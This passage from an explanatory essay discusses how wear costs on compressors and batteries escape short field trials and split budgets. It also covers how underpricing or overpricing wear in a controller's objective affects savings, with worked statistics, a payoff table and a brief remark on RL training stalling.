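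Most trials end too soon for wear to show. Of the 198 field tests with a known length in Khabbazi and colleagues' review, 41% lasted less than a week, 30% lasted a month or more, and the longest ran for a year. Only 13 of the 104 papers in the review report the costs of installing, running or maintaining the controller, or discuss related problems.

The review includes a smaller example of the same error. In homes, the average cost saving was 57% in tests shorter than a week and 22% in longer ones. Khabbazi and colleagues suggest that a new controller starts with warm walls and floors and lets them cool, and the cost of reheating them is then counted against the old controller. In a short test, the heat taken from the building looks like a saving. Researchers can correct this by testing for a month, because the walls warm up again within days. But if a controller shortens a compressor's life,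 the replacement cost may not appear for ten years, so a month-long test would miss it.

### How many machine-years a trial would need

Suppose 2% of compressors fail each year under the old controller and 3% under the new one. An engineer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and no more than a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. A standard formula gives the number of machine-years needed under each controller:

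n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the yearly failure rates. The result is

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.0001 ≈ 3,820

or about 7,640 machine-years in total. A plant with four compressors would have to run for 955 years under each controller. A company with 2,000 similar machines could put half of them under each controller and have its answer in just under four years.

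In a one-year trial with 100 machines under each controller, the engineer would expect two failures under the old controller and three under the new one. Although the new controller's true failure rate is 50% higher, its group would have no more failures than the old one's in about two out of five such trials.

Even the large trial depends on the failure rate rising immediately. If parts take years to fail, as Kumar expects in old power plants, the first year might show no difference however many machines took part.

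A loss that is impossible to detect may still be small. If each failure costs €40,000, the extra percentage point in the annual failure rate costs an average of €400 per machine per year. An owner who saves €5,000 per machine per year on electricity still gains €4,600, but one who saves only €300 loses €100, and no affordable trial would reveal that loss.

Counting starts gives an answer much sooner. If a new controller raises the average from 1 start a day to 1.5, and starts occur independently, a similar calculation shows that a trial on a single machine would need about 80 days under each controller. Hot spells would make the starts cluster, so a real trial would take longer, but one season might be enough. The engineer would still need a model to estimate how many failures the extra starts will cause.

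### When one budget gains and another pays

Even an accurate price of wear has no effect if the people who choose the objective don't pay for repairs. Suppose a contractor installs a controller in exchange for half the energy savings over five years, while the building's owner pays for maintenance. One way of running the compressors saves €1,000 of electricity but uses up €1,500 of their life. The contractor earns €500. The owner keeps the other €500 but loses €1,500 of compressor life, and is €1,000 worse off.

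The same thing can happen within one company. An energy manager gets credit for saving €1,000 this year, and the maintenance department pays for new compressors eight years later. Neither has to be careless, because each budget is correct for the costs it covers.

Making the contractor pay for repairs during the contract covers only the damage that appears within those five years. Subtracting the cost of wear before sharing the savings would work better. The contractor's half would then be a loss of €250, so it would avoid running the compressors this way. But the two sides would first have to agree on a price for wear. A limit on starts would avoid that negotiation.

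Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare incomplete objectives with incomplete contracts in economics. Contracts omit terms because the drafters overlook them, because the terms are hard to enforce, or because anticipating and drafting for every case costs too much. A clause on compressor wear would be hard to enforce, since neither side could easily prove what caused a breakdown. Battery owners faced similar difficulties when they complained about the signal from PJM, the grid operator.

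If the maintenance department chooses the settings, the incentive reverses. A manager who pays for repairs but not for electricity has reason to forbid almost every start, however much energy it would save.

### When the price of wear is too high

Overpricing wear has the same effect as giving the maintenance department control. Suppose each start causes €10 of wear to a chiller, and 200 times a year an extra start would save electricity, with savings spread evenly between €0 and €40. The controller makes an extra start only if the saving exceeds the price of wear in its objective.

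| Price of wear per start | Extra starts made | Yearly savings minus true wear |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | 200 | €2,000 |
| €5 | 175 | €2,188 |
| €10 | 150 | €2,250 |
| €20 | 100 | €2,000 |
| €40 | 0 | €0 |

Leaving wear out of the objective costs this owner €250 a year, the same as pricing it at double its true cost. Pricing it at four times its true cost loses €2,250 a year, because the controller then never starts the second chiller to save energy. If the designer can't estimate the cost of a start to within a factor of two, ignoring wear might be the safer choice here.

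The answer changes when the controller has many opportunities that each save very little, which is when leaving wear out does the most harm. If savings on the same 200 occasions are spread between €0 and €12, a controller that ignores wear makes every start and leaves the owner €800 worse off over the year. The correct wear price gains the owner only €33, so a price of €40, which prevents every start, loses almost nothing. Grid batteries often resemble this case, because small price differences are much more common than large ones.

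A designer can also count the same wear twice. If a maintenance contract already charges the owner for each start, adding the same share of the compressor's replacement cost doubles the price. With batteries, a designer might limit the state of charge to between 10% and 90% to avoid damage, then add a cost for deep cycles that was calculated without that limit. A cycling cost based on the battery's total ageing is also too high if it includes calendar ageing that would have happened without the cycle.

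A high wear penalty can also hinder learning in RL. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can stall near a poor option if that option gets a middling reward and the agent is initially more likely to choose it than the best one. A machine that stays off incurs no wear penalty, so an agent whose early attempts at running it are clumsy and expensive may settle for leaving it idle. This might partly explain why Wong and colleagues' agents struggled to learn anything useful when the reward penalised frequent switching.

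Overpricing wear is at least as hard to notice as wear itself. An idle battery has no repair bills and loses capacity slowly, so its records show no sign of a problem. To work out how much income was lost, the owner would have to simulate the same year of prices with a lower charge for wear, using an ageing model that may have caused the overpricing.
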